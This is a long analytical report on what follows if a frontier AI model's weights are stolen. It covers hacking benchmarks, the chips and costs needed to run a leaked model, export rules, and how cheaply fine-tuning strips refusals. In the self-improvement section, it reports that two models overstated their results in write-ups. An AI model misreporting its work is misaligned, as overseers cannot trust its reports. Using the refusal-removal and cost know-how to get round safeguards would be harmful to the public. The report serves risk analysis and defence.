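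Anthropic tested the new model, GLM-5.3, against its own models. In one test, the models had to build a complete exploit for a known bug in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In a second test, which used 100 tasks from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of the tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. The small differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview could easily be due to chance. These results are consistent with Epoch's longer lag of six to seven months for hacking in general, because a model can nearly match the leader at one skill and still trail on a broad index.

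*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) described Glasswing as a head start for defenders and said that models with similar abilities now existed. Simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests. Anthropic sells a competing product and has an interest in the comparison, but AISI had also found that safeguards were barely an obstacle when it tested earlier open-weight models.

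A leak of Mythos Preview's weights would have shortened this interval. If somebody had posted them publicly on 22 May, defenders would have had 45 days instead of about 140, and nearly all the flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software would still have been unpatched. The same leak in September would have made much less difference, because by then anyone could download GLM-5.3.

Even a finished patch does not protect people at once. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied the time between Mozilla publishing a fix's code and sending the fix to Firefox users. The published code reveals where the flaw is, and GLM-5.3 used it to build working attacks on six recent Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. A user only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer. Each fix from a project like Glasswing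 could therefore help attackers for a while, unless the software's developer shipped it quickly.

A series of critical flaws came to light in October 2026, including some in the software-development platform GitLab, and people began to call the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw this as a sign that the risks from AI hacking had started to appear. Emergency security teams were under strain, but he thought the system seemed to be working, with more people and money going into repairs. The surge in disclosures is not by itself evidence of a surge in attacks, because defenders know about disclosed flaws, but it suggests that five months was not long enough to finish the repairs.

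Preparing for a biological attack would probably take longer. A software company can send a patch to millions of machines in a day, but new vaccines need trials and factories, and DNA screening works only if the companies that make DNA take part. Toner thought this buffer had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats. If open-weight models follow within four to ten months, there is already very little time to build these defences, and a leak could remove most of it.

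## What it takes to run a leaked model

Someone who steals a model still needs chips to run it. Developers seldom publish the size of their closed models, so the best public guide to what a thief would need is a large open-weight model. Moonshot AI released the weights of one, Kimi K3, on 27 July 2026. The model's documentation, *Kimi K3*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. K3 came close to the best closed models of that summer on many tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, it scored 88.3, against 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

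### Memory and computation

A model has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it, and the weights take up

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Moonshot stores K3's 2.8 trillion weights at four bits, or half a byte, each, for a total of 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes ten chips (1,400 / 141 ≈ 9.9). That would leave almost no room for working memory, where the model keeps intermediate results for each conversation to avoid recalculating them for every new token. The true total is a little higher, because Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* deployment guide lists four-bit precision for only part of the model.

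Working set-ups are therefore larger. vLLM is a free program for serving models, and its *Kimi K3* (2026) gives a tested configuration for K3 on two servers with eight H200s each. NVIDIA's guide uses 32 H200s for one copy. K3 "can barely fit" on a single server with eight of the newer B300 chips, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). Northflank, a hosting company, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for commercial use and has not published a minimum.

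The amount of computation is smaller than K3's size suggests. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its weights belong to separate blocks called experts. For each token, the model picks 16 of the 896 experts in a layer and ignores the rest. All of them still have to be in memory, because the next token may need different ones. Only 104 billion parameters are active for any one token, and each takes part in about one multiplication and one addition:

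computation per token ≈ 2 × active parameters = 2 × 104 billion = 208 billion operations

An H200 can carry out roughly a thousand trillion operations a second. If arithmetic were the only limit, ten of them could produce about 48,000 tokens a second.

### Why each extra user costs less

The model runs much slower than that for a single user. Before calculating each token, the chips have to fetch 52 gigabytes of active weights from memory, at half a byte per weight. Ten H200s, each reading 4.8 terabytes a second, need about 1.1 milliseconds to fetch the weights and only 0.02 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, so they would spend 98% of that time waiting for data. Passing results between chips takes even longer. vLLM's developers measured 118 tokens a second for one user on 16 GB300s, which are faster chips than the H200.

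Operators reduce the waste by batching, which means calculating the next token for many users in the same pass. The chips fetch each set of weights once and use it for every user who needs it.

Mixture-of-experts models need bigger batches to get this benefit. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that different users' tokens activate different experts, so the chips have to fetch more weights as the batch grows. If K3 chose experts at random, a batch of 200 tokens would use 97% of the experts in each layer, but each expert would handle fewer than four tokens on average. For each expert to average 100 tokens, the batch would have to be 5,600 tokens. An operator also needs many chips for a batch that size, so that each chip holds only a few experts and has memory left for the users' conversations.

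DeepSeek published figures for one day of serving its V3 and R1 models in February 2025. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports that the company used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 made to comply with export rules. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the day cost $87,072. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* reports that the models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, so the cost was 52 cents per million output tokens. At R1's full price, the same tokens would have brought in $562,027. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second, so the system must have been generating more than 90,000 answers at once on average.

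DeepSeek also moved servers to research and training at night, when customer demand fell and the chips would otherwise have sat idle, according to DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025).

Running K3 for a single user costs about $188 per million tokens, assuming 16 chips at $5 an hour each, or $80 an hour in total, and a speed of 118 tokens a second. The assumed $5 is higher than the H100 rent of about $1.75 to $2.50 an hour that Lee's *Are frontier labs making 80+% gross margins on LLM inference?* gives for a long contract in 2025, because newer chips on a short contract cost more. The single-user cost per token is more than 100 times that of DeepSeek's models, even after adjusting for K3 having 2.8 times as many active parameters.

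### What free software supplies

Much of the know-how for serving a model efficiently is available to anyone. In May 2025 a group of outside developers ran DeepSeek's model on 96 rented H100s with their own free program, SGLang, and nearly matched DeepSeek's reported throughput. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) puts their cost at 20 cents per million output tokens, about a fifth of DeepSeek's own price. Like these developers, a thief would have the advantage of not having paid to train the model.

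The free programs quickly add support for new models. vLLM could run K3 on the day Moonshot released the weights, and one command starts the model on a suitable server. The software groups users' requests into batches, divides the model among the chips and reuses its work when several prompts begin with the same text. It also supports speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Speculative decoding raised K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second.

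But the programmers who did this had help that a thief would lack. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3's design broke most of the assumptions built into existing serving software. The SGLang team worked with Moonshot and Nvidia to support it, and the company Inferact trained a draft model specifically for K3. Someone with a leaked model of unusual design would have to do this kind of work alone and in secret.

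Poor software can waste most of a chip's capacity. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks serving speeds, found that DeepSeek V4 ran badly on AMD's chips in the first days after the model's release, and that AMD's engineers had made it more than 100 times faster by day 26. A company selling access could not compete at the early speeds, though they would be tolerable for someone who needs only a few answers.

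### Three kinds of holder

The table gives rough costs for three holders of a leaked model the size of K3. The first two rows are based on DeepSeek's figures, with the number of chips multiplied by 2.8, the ratio of active parameters. The third is based on vLLM's measurements and the assumed rent of $5 an hour.

| Holder | Assumed use | Chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm selling access | 168 billion output tokens a day, as at DeepSeek | about 5,100 | $89 million a year |
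| State agencies | 100,000 staff, each using a million output tokens a day | about 3,000 | $53 million a year |
| Small group | 5,000 answers of 10,000 tokens, once | 16 | $3,000 to $9,400 |

A firm running a leaked model pays about as much per token as the developer would, and saves only the cost of training. The SGLang team's result suggests that if the firm can fill its batches with requests, it can undercut a developer that has to recover that cost. Banerjee's argument about prices is therefore weaker for a firm with enough chips. Finding customers would be harder, since few businesses would openly buy access to a stolen model.

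An AI agent that writes about 12 tokens a second around the clock produces a million tokens a day. If every official ran ten agents, the state would need 30,000 chips and about $530 million a year. A large country could pay that, but it might not be able to get the chips.

The small group's cost depends on how fast the model runs. Generating its 5,000 answers would take nearly five days at 118 tokens a second, or a day and a half with a good draft model. Sending many questions at once would lower the cost further.

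Someone running a leaked model may not need to rent hardware. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a post on Hugging Face, proposes running K3 on an old two-processor server with help from a graphics card. Such a server's memory can deliver about 400 gigabytes a second. If the processors had to read all 52 gigabytes of active weights for each token, they would produce at most eight tokens a second, though the graphics card could take over some of the work. At that rate, 3,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take four to five days.

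A law-abiding cloud provider would probably refuse anyone it knew to be running stolen weights, because it could be liable under trade secret law. But it would seldom know, because providers do not normally inspect the files that customers load onto rented chips, and a leaked model looks much like a lawful one. Providers mostly check who the customer is. For example, the US rules of January 2026 on selling H200s to China require exporters to describe how the buyer vets its customers and to list remote users in certain countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

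Computing providers can refuse the firm more easily than the state or the small group, because the firm has to advertise and the developer can complain to whoever hosts it. American and European providers would probably drop it, so it would need its own chips or a host beyond the reach of American and European courts. A state can use its own data centres. A small group renting 16 chips for a few days looks like any start-up trying out an open-weight model, so most providers would have no reason to turn it away unless it failed an identity or sanctions check.

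### What one break-in costs

A test by AISI suggests how much harm someone could do on a small budget. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing whether AI models can break in unaided. It designed the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network followed many good security practices and, unlike AISI's earlier ones, had no deliberate weakness for a model to find.

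OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the test network in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

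AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the researchers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary OpenAI customer could do. They are closer to what someone with the weights could do. The test was also easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and a set-up error gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended.

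The $168 estimates the cost of using OpenAI's model, but a thief would pay for chips instead. OpenAI does not publish the model's size. If it ran at the same speed on 16 chips at $5 an hour each, the median run would cost about $1,230, and on 64 chips about $4,900. Running several attacks at once would lower the cost of each. Real defenders might stop most attempts, but a hundred attempts at AISI's median cost would total only $16,800.

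The inference costs Ord points to would therefore do little to deter a criminal gang that can earn more than a few thousand dollars from one successful break-in. An open-weight model might be enough for easier targets. AISI found in earlier tests that open-weight models cost much less to run on hacking tasks than closed ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

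### Chip export rules

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly to limit Chinese developers' computing power. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries have also needed a licence to receive the chips since November 2023.

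BIS took the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips that it could not import, as long as they were in a data centre in another country.

A new rule narrowed that gap on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based in, or have an ultimate parent based in, China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.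 Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule also requires licences for many chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass the chips on.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the number of bits it handles in each operation. The Compute Law Blog gives a limit of 21,000 units per chip for the class that includes the H200, so exceeding the threshold takes more than 570 such chips. The firm and the state in the table would both need several times that many. The small group's 16 chips come to less than 3% of the threshold.

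The threshold may restrict training more than inference. A large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, while copies of a finished model can run independently. At 16 chips a copy, a data centre could run about 35 copies of K3 without crossing the threshold. BIS counts linked data centres together, but a holder could run more copies in unlinked ones.

The rule also formally abolished an export-control category for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. Abolishing it makes little difference to thieves, because they would have ignored the licence requirement.

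Holders who cannot get the newest chips pay more for each answer. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* estimates that a million tokens from DeepSeek's R1 cost 8 cents on Nvidia's GB200 system and 59 cents on the older H100, at the same speed per user. In the firm's *DeepSeek R1 — GB300 NVL72 vs H200 Performance per Dollar*, the cost gap between the GB300 and the H200 grows from about fourfold to eightfold as each user's answers get faster. Both comparisons assume the costs of a large cloud company, and smaller buyers would probably pay more whichever chip they used.

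A shortage of chips can also make theft more attractive. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A company in that position would gain more from a stolen model than one that could soon train its own. Slower releases from Moonshot would also keep a stolen American model valuable for longer, unless another open-weight developer filled the gap.

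## When fine-tuning by outsiders closes the gap

A leaked model starts falling behind its developer's newest one as soon as someone copies it, but whoever holds the copy can change it. Outsiders can remove its restrictions for a few thousand dollars and cheaply supply most of the newer facts it lacks through search tools, but a lasting improvement in its abilities can cost millions.

### Removing the restrictions

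A model's trained refusals are part of its weights, so anyone with the file can alter them. Anthropic measured how much work this takes on GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model that nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. Vonk reports that Anthropic's researchers used about 2,200 chip-hours, which cost roughly $4,400. The share of clearly harmful requests that the model refused fell from more than 90% to between 2% and 12%, and it did as well as before on science questions. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 chip-hours, or $1,200.

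OpenAI had a similar result with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model further, rewarding it for complying. Afterward it refused nearly 0% of unsafe requests and kept its score on a test of difficult science questions.

Once one person has done this work, everybody else can download the result. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed. The platform's rules forbid models designed to gain unauthorised access or write malicious code, but a model without refusals was not necessarily designed for either purpose. In October,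 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking, but left many similar ones up.

People disagree about how much these uploads matter. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it only "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but thought it unhelpful to offer everyone a model with them already removed. A thief who keeps a stolen model private has to pay the few thousand dollars to remove its safeguards, but that wouldn't stop anyone able to steal it. If the model leaks publicly, people who could never have removed the safeguards themselves get an unrestricted version too.

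How much outsiders gain by removing a model's safeguards depends on how well those safeguards worked. The safety non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking and risky biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Removing safeguards would therefore have changed little for GLM-5.2 on these tasks, but a great deal for a leaked Opus 4.7.

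In Anthropic's tests, reported by Fasano and colleagues, a false cover story often got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Editing GLM-5.3's weights removed its safeguards every time. Claude's users cannot edit its weights, but someone with a leaked copy could.

### Attempts to make removal harder

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive such changes. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method that repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model for harm, then adjusts the original weights so that the simulated attack would have gained less. The researchers used it both to preserve refusals and to restrict knowledge useful for making weapons, and concluded that it was the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks they tried.

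*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites two other groups who found that the method held up poorly against fine-tuning attacks and left models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien's team left it out of their own comparison because they thought it too resource-intensive and delicate. They add that attackers could consistently defeat existing techniques of this kind in a few hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples.

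One explanation is that post-training mostly covers up what a model learned earlier, so a little more training can uncover it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried to keep models from learning dangerous material at all. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For the filtered models, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The stricter filter discarded all of the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the main training set. A milder version sent some of them to a small language model that judged whether the content was a concern. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

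The team then tested the models on questions about harmless biology that is closely related to dangerous biology. A model could score 46% on the standard test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the team removed the questions that models could guess without reading them. On a version of the test that did not show the answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on general knowledge and common sense.

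The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been filtered out. That is more than ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards withstood. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

These are good results, but the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two H200 chips and used 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. A state could run an attack thousands of times larger. The filtered models also answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. A second safeguard helped against this, but no combination of safeguards resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right text could read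 it themselves, so the model may add little.

It is also unclear how well filtering works on larger models. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount of text in several biology datasets. It had not cut those datasets for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both models and found they did about equally well in biology, so halving the datasets was apparently not enough to make gpt-oss weaker in the subject.

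Igor Shilov and colleagues tried a related idea in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They steered what the model learned from unwanted text into a small set of weights, then erased those weights after training, instead of removing the text beforehand. An attacker needed seven times as many fine-tuning steps to restore the knowledge as they did with an earlier method of making models forget. But the model had only 254 million weights, and GLM-5.3 has about 3,000 times as many.

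None of this is likely to work for hacking. Z.ai wrote in the documentation for *GLM-5.3* that the model's hacking skill had developed faster than expected as the company scaled up post-training. If that skill grows out of general programming ability, a developer cannot filter it out without making the model worse at programming.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company with a closed model could leave risky biological knowledge out of the weights and keep it in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for trusted users. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't have this option. They were thinking of ordinary customers, but it would also help after a leak, because the database would stay on the developer's servers and a thief would have to find the missing material elsewhere.

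### Raising a model's abilities

In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how much people can improve a finished model. They reviewed published techniques such as better prompts, web browsing and choosing the best of several answers, and estimated how much more computing power the developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement from each. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

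These estimates suggest that outsiders could improve a leaked model a great deal for little money. But the estimates are based on 2023 models, whose developers had not yet applied most of the techniques themselves. Developers have since put much more into these techniques, and Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from them. Someone who steals a finished model in 2026 gets those gains with the weights and has fewer easy improvements left to make.

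OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss showed how hard it can be to achieve the remaining gains. Before OpenAI released the weights, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker who had expert staff, could collect specialised data and could spend perhaps several million dollars on computing, but could not train such a model from scratch. They used the same training software OpenAI used for its own reasoning models.

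In biology, the model improved considerably, mainly because it no longer refused and had got better at using a web browser. It scored higher than human experts on one set of written questions, but still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the team had made training data for that weakness. On OpenAI's own tests, it beat o3, a closed model released four months earlier, by one point on one benchmark and trailed it on the others. The two were about equal on a set of outside tests.

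The team gained almost nothing in hacking. They trained the model on 264 puzzles that require breaking into a program or decoding a message. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, possibly by chance. Without hints from the researchers, both the model and o3 failed every task in simulated networks. The model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help, and web searches helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures were general, such as giving up too early or misusing a tool, and its original training had already targeted those.

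OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the altered model did not reach the company's "High" level of risk in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in that conclusion. Wallace and colleagues listed reasons they might have underestimated the danger, including small training sets and simple software around the model. They also expected that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued.

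GLM-5.3 shows that much larger gains are possible without a new base model. Z.ai announced it two months after GLM-5.2 and kept the same base, which has 753 billion weights. 吕 (2026), in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, attributes the improvement to longer post-training, more varied practice tasks and more reinforcement learning. These are some of Z.ai's scores before and after:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
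|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (command-line work) | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long programming tasks) | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4 | 54.4 |

GLM-5.3 also scored higher on a test of office and professional work than Kimi K3, which has nearly four times as many weights. Z.ai believes its base model is still far from its limit.

Z.ai's gains are a rough upper limit on what outsiders might achieve, because the company was improving its own model. It had the original training data and code, engineers who had built the earlier version, and more than a dozen security teams testing the model on real software. A thief would have to replace most of that. Z.ai's and OpenAI's results probably also differ because the companies did different amounts of training. A few hundred puzzles add little practice for a model that has already had a lot.

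Companies have nonetheless built successful products on models that others trained. In 2025 the search company Perplexity offered a research tool that was apparently DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing added. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released a model called Composer 2 and soon acknowledged that it was built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base, and the rest went into Cursor's own training.

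That ratio gives a rough idea of the price. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train K2.5, and three times that is about 1.7 × 10^25. H200s running at 40% of their top speed of roughly a thousand trillion operations a second would need 12 million chip-hours, which would cost $24 million at $2 an hour. The true figure could be quite different, since reinforcement learning often uses chips less efficiently and Cursor may have counted differently. But the $24 million estimate is about 20,000 times what Anthropic thought an experienced team would spend on removing refusals.

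A leaked model might also help improve itself, because models can already write and run training code. Inventing better training methods is harder. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported on a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had thousands of dollars for experiments to find a training method as good as a recent human invention they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the human method.

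Someone with a stolen copy of either older model could not expect it to design its own upgrades. It could still save them work in applying published methods, which is the kind of improvement most outsiders would attempt. They would need enough expertise to notice when the model's reports were too optimistic.

### Out-of-date knowledge

A model learns facts from its training data, so it has no information about anything after its training cutoff, the date its developer stopped collecting that data. The cutoff usually falls well before the model's release. For gpt-oss it was June 2024, 14 months before anyone could download the weights. A leaked snapshot is therefore out of date from the start, as is the developer's own copy.

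This matters less than it might seem, because a model can use facts it never learned. With a search tool, the model writes a query, and ordinary software fetches pages and adds their text to the prompt. The model then reads that text the same way it reads the user's question. In biology tests by O'Brien and colleagues, their filtered models had never seen most of the relevant material but could answer questions about it when the right passage was in the prompt.

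Free search software that connects a model to the web is also widely available, and the holder does not need the developer's permission to use it. An attacker who wants to exploit a newly published software flaw can give the model the flaw's description or the corrected code. The main drawback is the extra inference needed to process the fetched text each time.

Some knowledge is harder to supply in this way. A model trained to write a new programming language will probably write it better than one given only the manual. A search tool finds only published material, so it cannot replace the private data that a developer buys or collects from its customers.

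The other repair is continued training on recent text. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, because the software also has to work out how to adjust each weight. For a model like Kimi K3, which uses 208 billion operations per token in inference, ten billion tokens of new text would need

3 × 208 billion × 10 billion ≈ 6.2 × 10^21 operations

At 40% of an H200's top speed, this takes about 4,300 chip-hours, or $22,000 at $5 an hour. Memory is a bigger obstacle. Standard training needs about 16 bytes for each weight, or 45 terabytes for K3, which takes 320 H200s to hold. Those chips could finish the run in about 14 hours, and 320 is still below the threshold of roughly 570 H200s in the new American export rule. Methods that train only a small add-on to the model need far fewer chips.

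A model that continues training only on new material tends to lose some of what it learned before, so engineers usually mix in older data. It may also lose some behaviors from post-training, such as following instructions and using tools well, and the holder of the weights would then have to restore them. For most purposes, a search tool is a simpler way to give the model current information, so stale knowledge gives the developer little protection.

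### How long an improvement lasts

Even a successful improvement loses its value as closed models get better. The Epoch Capabilities Index makes it possible to estimate how fast. Suppose outsiders improve their model once by *g* points and then continue to add *q* points a month, while the closed frontier rises by *r* points a month. If the gap was *G* before the improvement, then after *t* months it is

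gap = *G* − *g* + (*r* − *q*) × *t*

If the outsiders stop after the first improvement, *q* is zero and the gap returns to its old size after *g*/*r* months.

Epoch AI estimated that in early 2026 open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, which suggests that the frontier rises by 2 points a month. At that rate, an outside improvement worth 8 points would close the gap, but the full gap would return four months later.

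The scores of individual models suggest a slower rise. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or roughly 1 point a month. Measuring from o3, which came out in April 2025, gives nearly the same rate. This rate is lower than the earlier estimate mainly because Epoch uses a lenient rule for when a model has caught up, which shortens the lag without shrinking the gap. One point a month is probably closer to the truth, and at that rate an 8-point improvement would last about eight months.

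An 8-point improvement would be large, though. Moonshot gained 3.4 points between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, released less than three months apart, and Z.ai gained 3.3 points between GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 in just under two months. Both companies were working on their own models. The table shows how long the gap would take to return to its old size.

| Outside improvement | Frontier rises 2 points a month | Frontier rises 1 point a month |
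|---|---|---|
| 8 points, once | 4 months | 8 months |
| 3.3 points, once | 1.7 months | 3.3 months |
| 8 points, then 1 point a month | 8 months | the gap stays closed |

A leaked frontier model starts in a better position, because at first there is no gap. Suppose a thief copies a model scoring 158 on the day of its release, when the best free model scores 150, and improves it by 3.3 points over the next two months. If the scores of the best closed and free models both rise by a point a month, the thief's copy is by then slightly ahead of the best closed model. The closed frontier passes it nearly six weeks later. Free models catch up a little over 11 months after the theft, instead of the eight months it would have taken without the improvement.

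This calculation is only a rough guide, because the scores have wide margins of error and a model tuned for a single purpose may improve a lot at that purpose while its overall score hardly moves. The calculation also assumes that the improvement works only on the stolen model. If the technique is public, people will apply it to free models too, and the thief's advantage over them will not grow.

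Z.ai's results suggest that the frontier does move this fast. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), that model, released in June, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which put it about four months behind. Z.ai then more than doubled its score for building exploits, but Vonk reports that CAISI also placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models. The improvement kept the gap from growing but does not seem to have narrowed it.

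### Who can keep it up

A holder who wants to stay near the frontier has to keep improving the model. That takes a lot of computing power, skilled engineers and good training data, and a shortage of any one can limit the value of the others. OpenAI's team had plenty of computing power and skilled engineers, but attributed its limited success partly to narrow data. It also noted that assembling some of its biology datasets took more expertise than a novice would have. Cursor could pay for long training and had realistic tasks from its customers' programming work.

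Few thieves have all of this. A large AI company or a well-funded government programme might, and for them a leak could keep reducing the developer's lead for longer than the published lag suggests. But an organisation with those resources can start from a free model, as Cursor did. Compared with that, the leak gives it a head start of roughly four to ten months, the time by which free models trail, and its later progress comes from its own work. It could speed up that work by training on the answers of the developer's newer models, if it can access them.

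Hobbyists can make up for some of their lack of money by sharing their work, as they did with LLaMA. That requires a public leak. A spy agency that keeps a stolen model secret has to do all the work itself.

The attackers Nevo worries about have one fixed goal, so they do not have to keep up. If the stolen model is already good enough for that goal, removing its refusals may be the only change they need. A model that falls slightly short may still succeed after repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their altered gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them at least once. They thought this might be practical for a well-funded group searching published code for flaws on its own machines. Against a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert the defenders.

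## Whether a leak also exposes later versions

A leaked file contains nothing the developer made afterwards, but later models are not necessarily safe. The thief can still obtain later work through another theft, through a base model that the old and new models share, or through the answers the newer model gives its users. Someone with an ageing copy might do better to go after the newer models than to improve the old one. A stolen model might also help its holder's own researchers catch up with the developer.

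### Another theft

Every theft depends on some weakness, such as a corrupt employee, a stolen password or a flaw in a supplier's software. If the developer doesn't find and fix it, the next model can be stolen the same way. The thief may also have a second way in, as SlySoft did when it held back a spare player key until AACS LA had revoked the others.

How much this matters depends on how often the thief succeeds. Suppose a thief steals a new model on its release day once a year. The copy would be ahead of free models for four months of each year using Epoch AI's overall estimate of the lag, or nine months using the estimate from private benchmarks. An intruder with lasting access who copies every model as it is finished never falls behind, so the developer's updates offer no protection against them.

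The developer can tighten security in response to a theft only if it knows about the theft. Banerjee suggests training a model to respond distinctively to a secret passphrase. If a suspicious service appears, the developer can enter the passphrase to check whether the model is its own. This can't detect a copy that the thief keeps private, as Banerjee expects a state to do because getting caught would harm its diplomatic relations.

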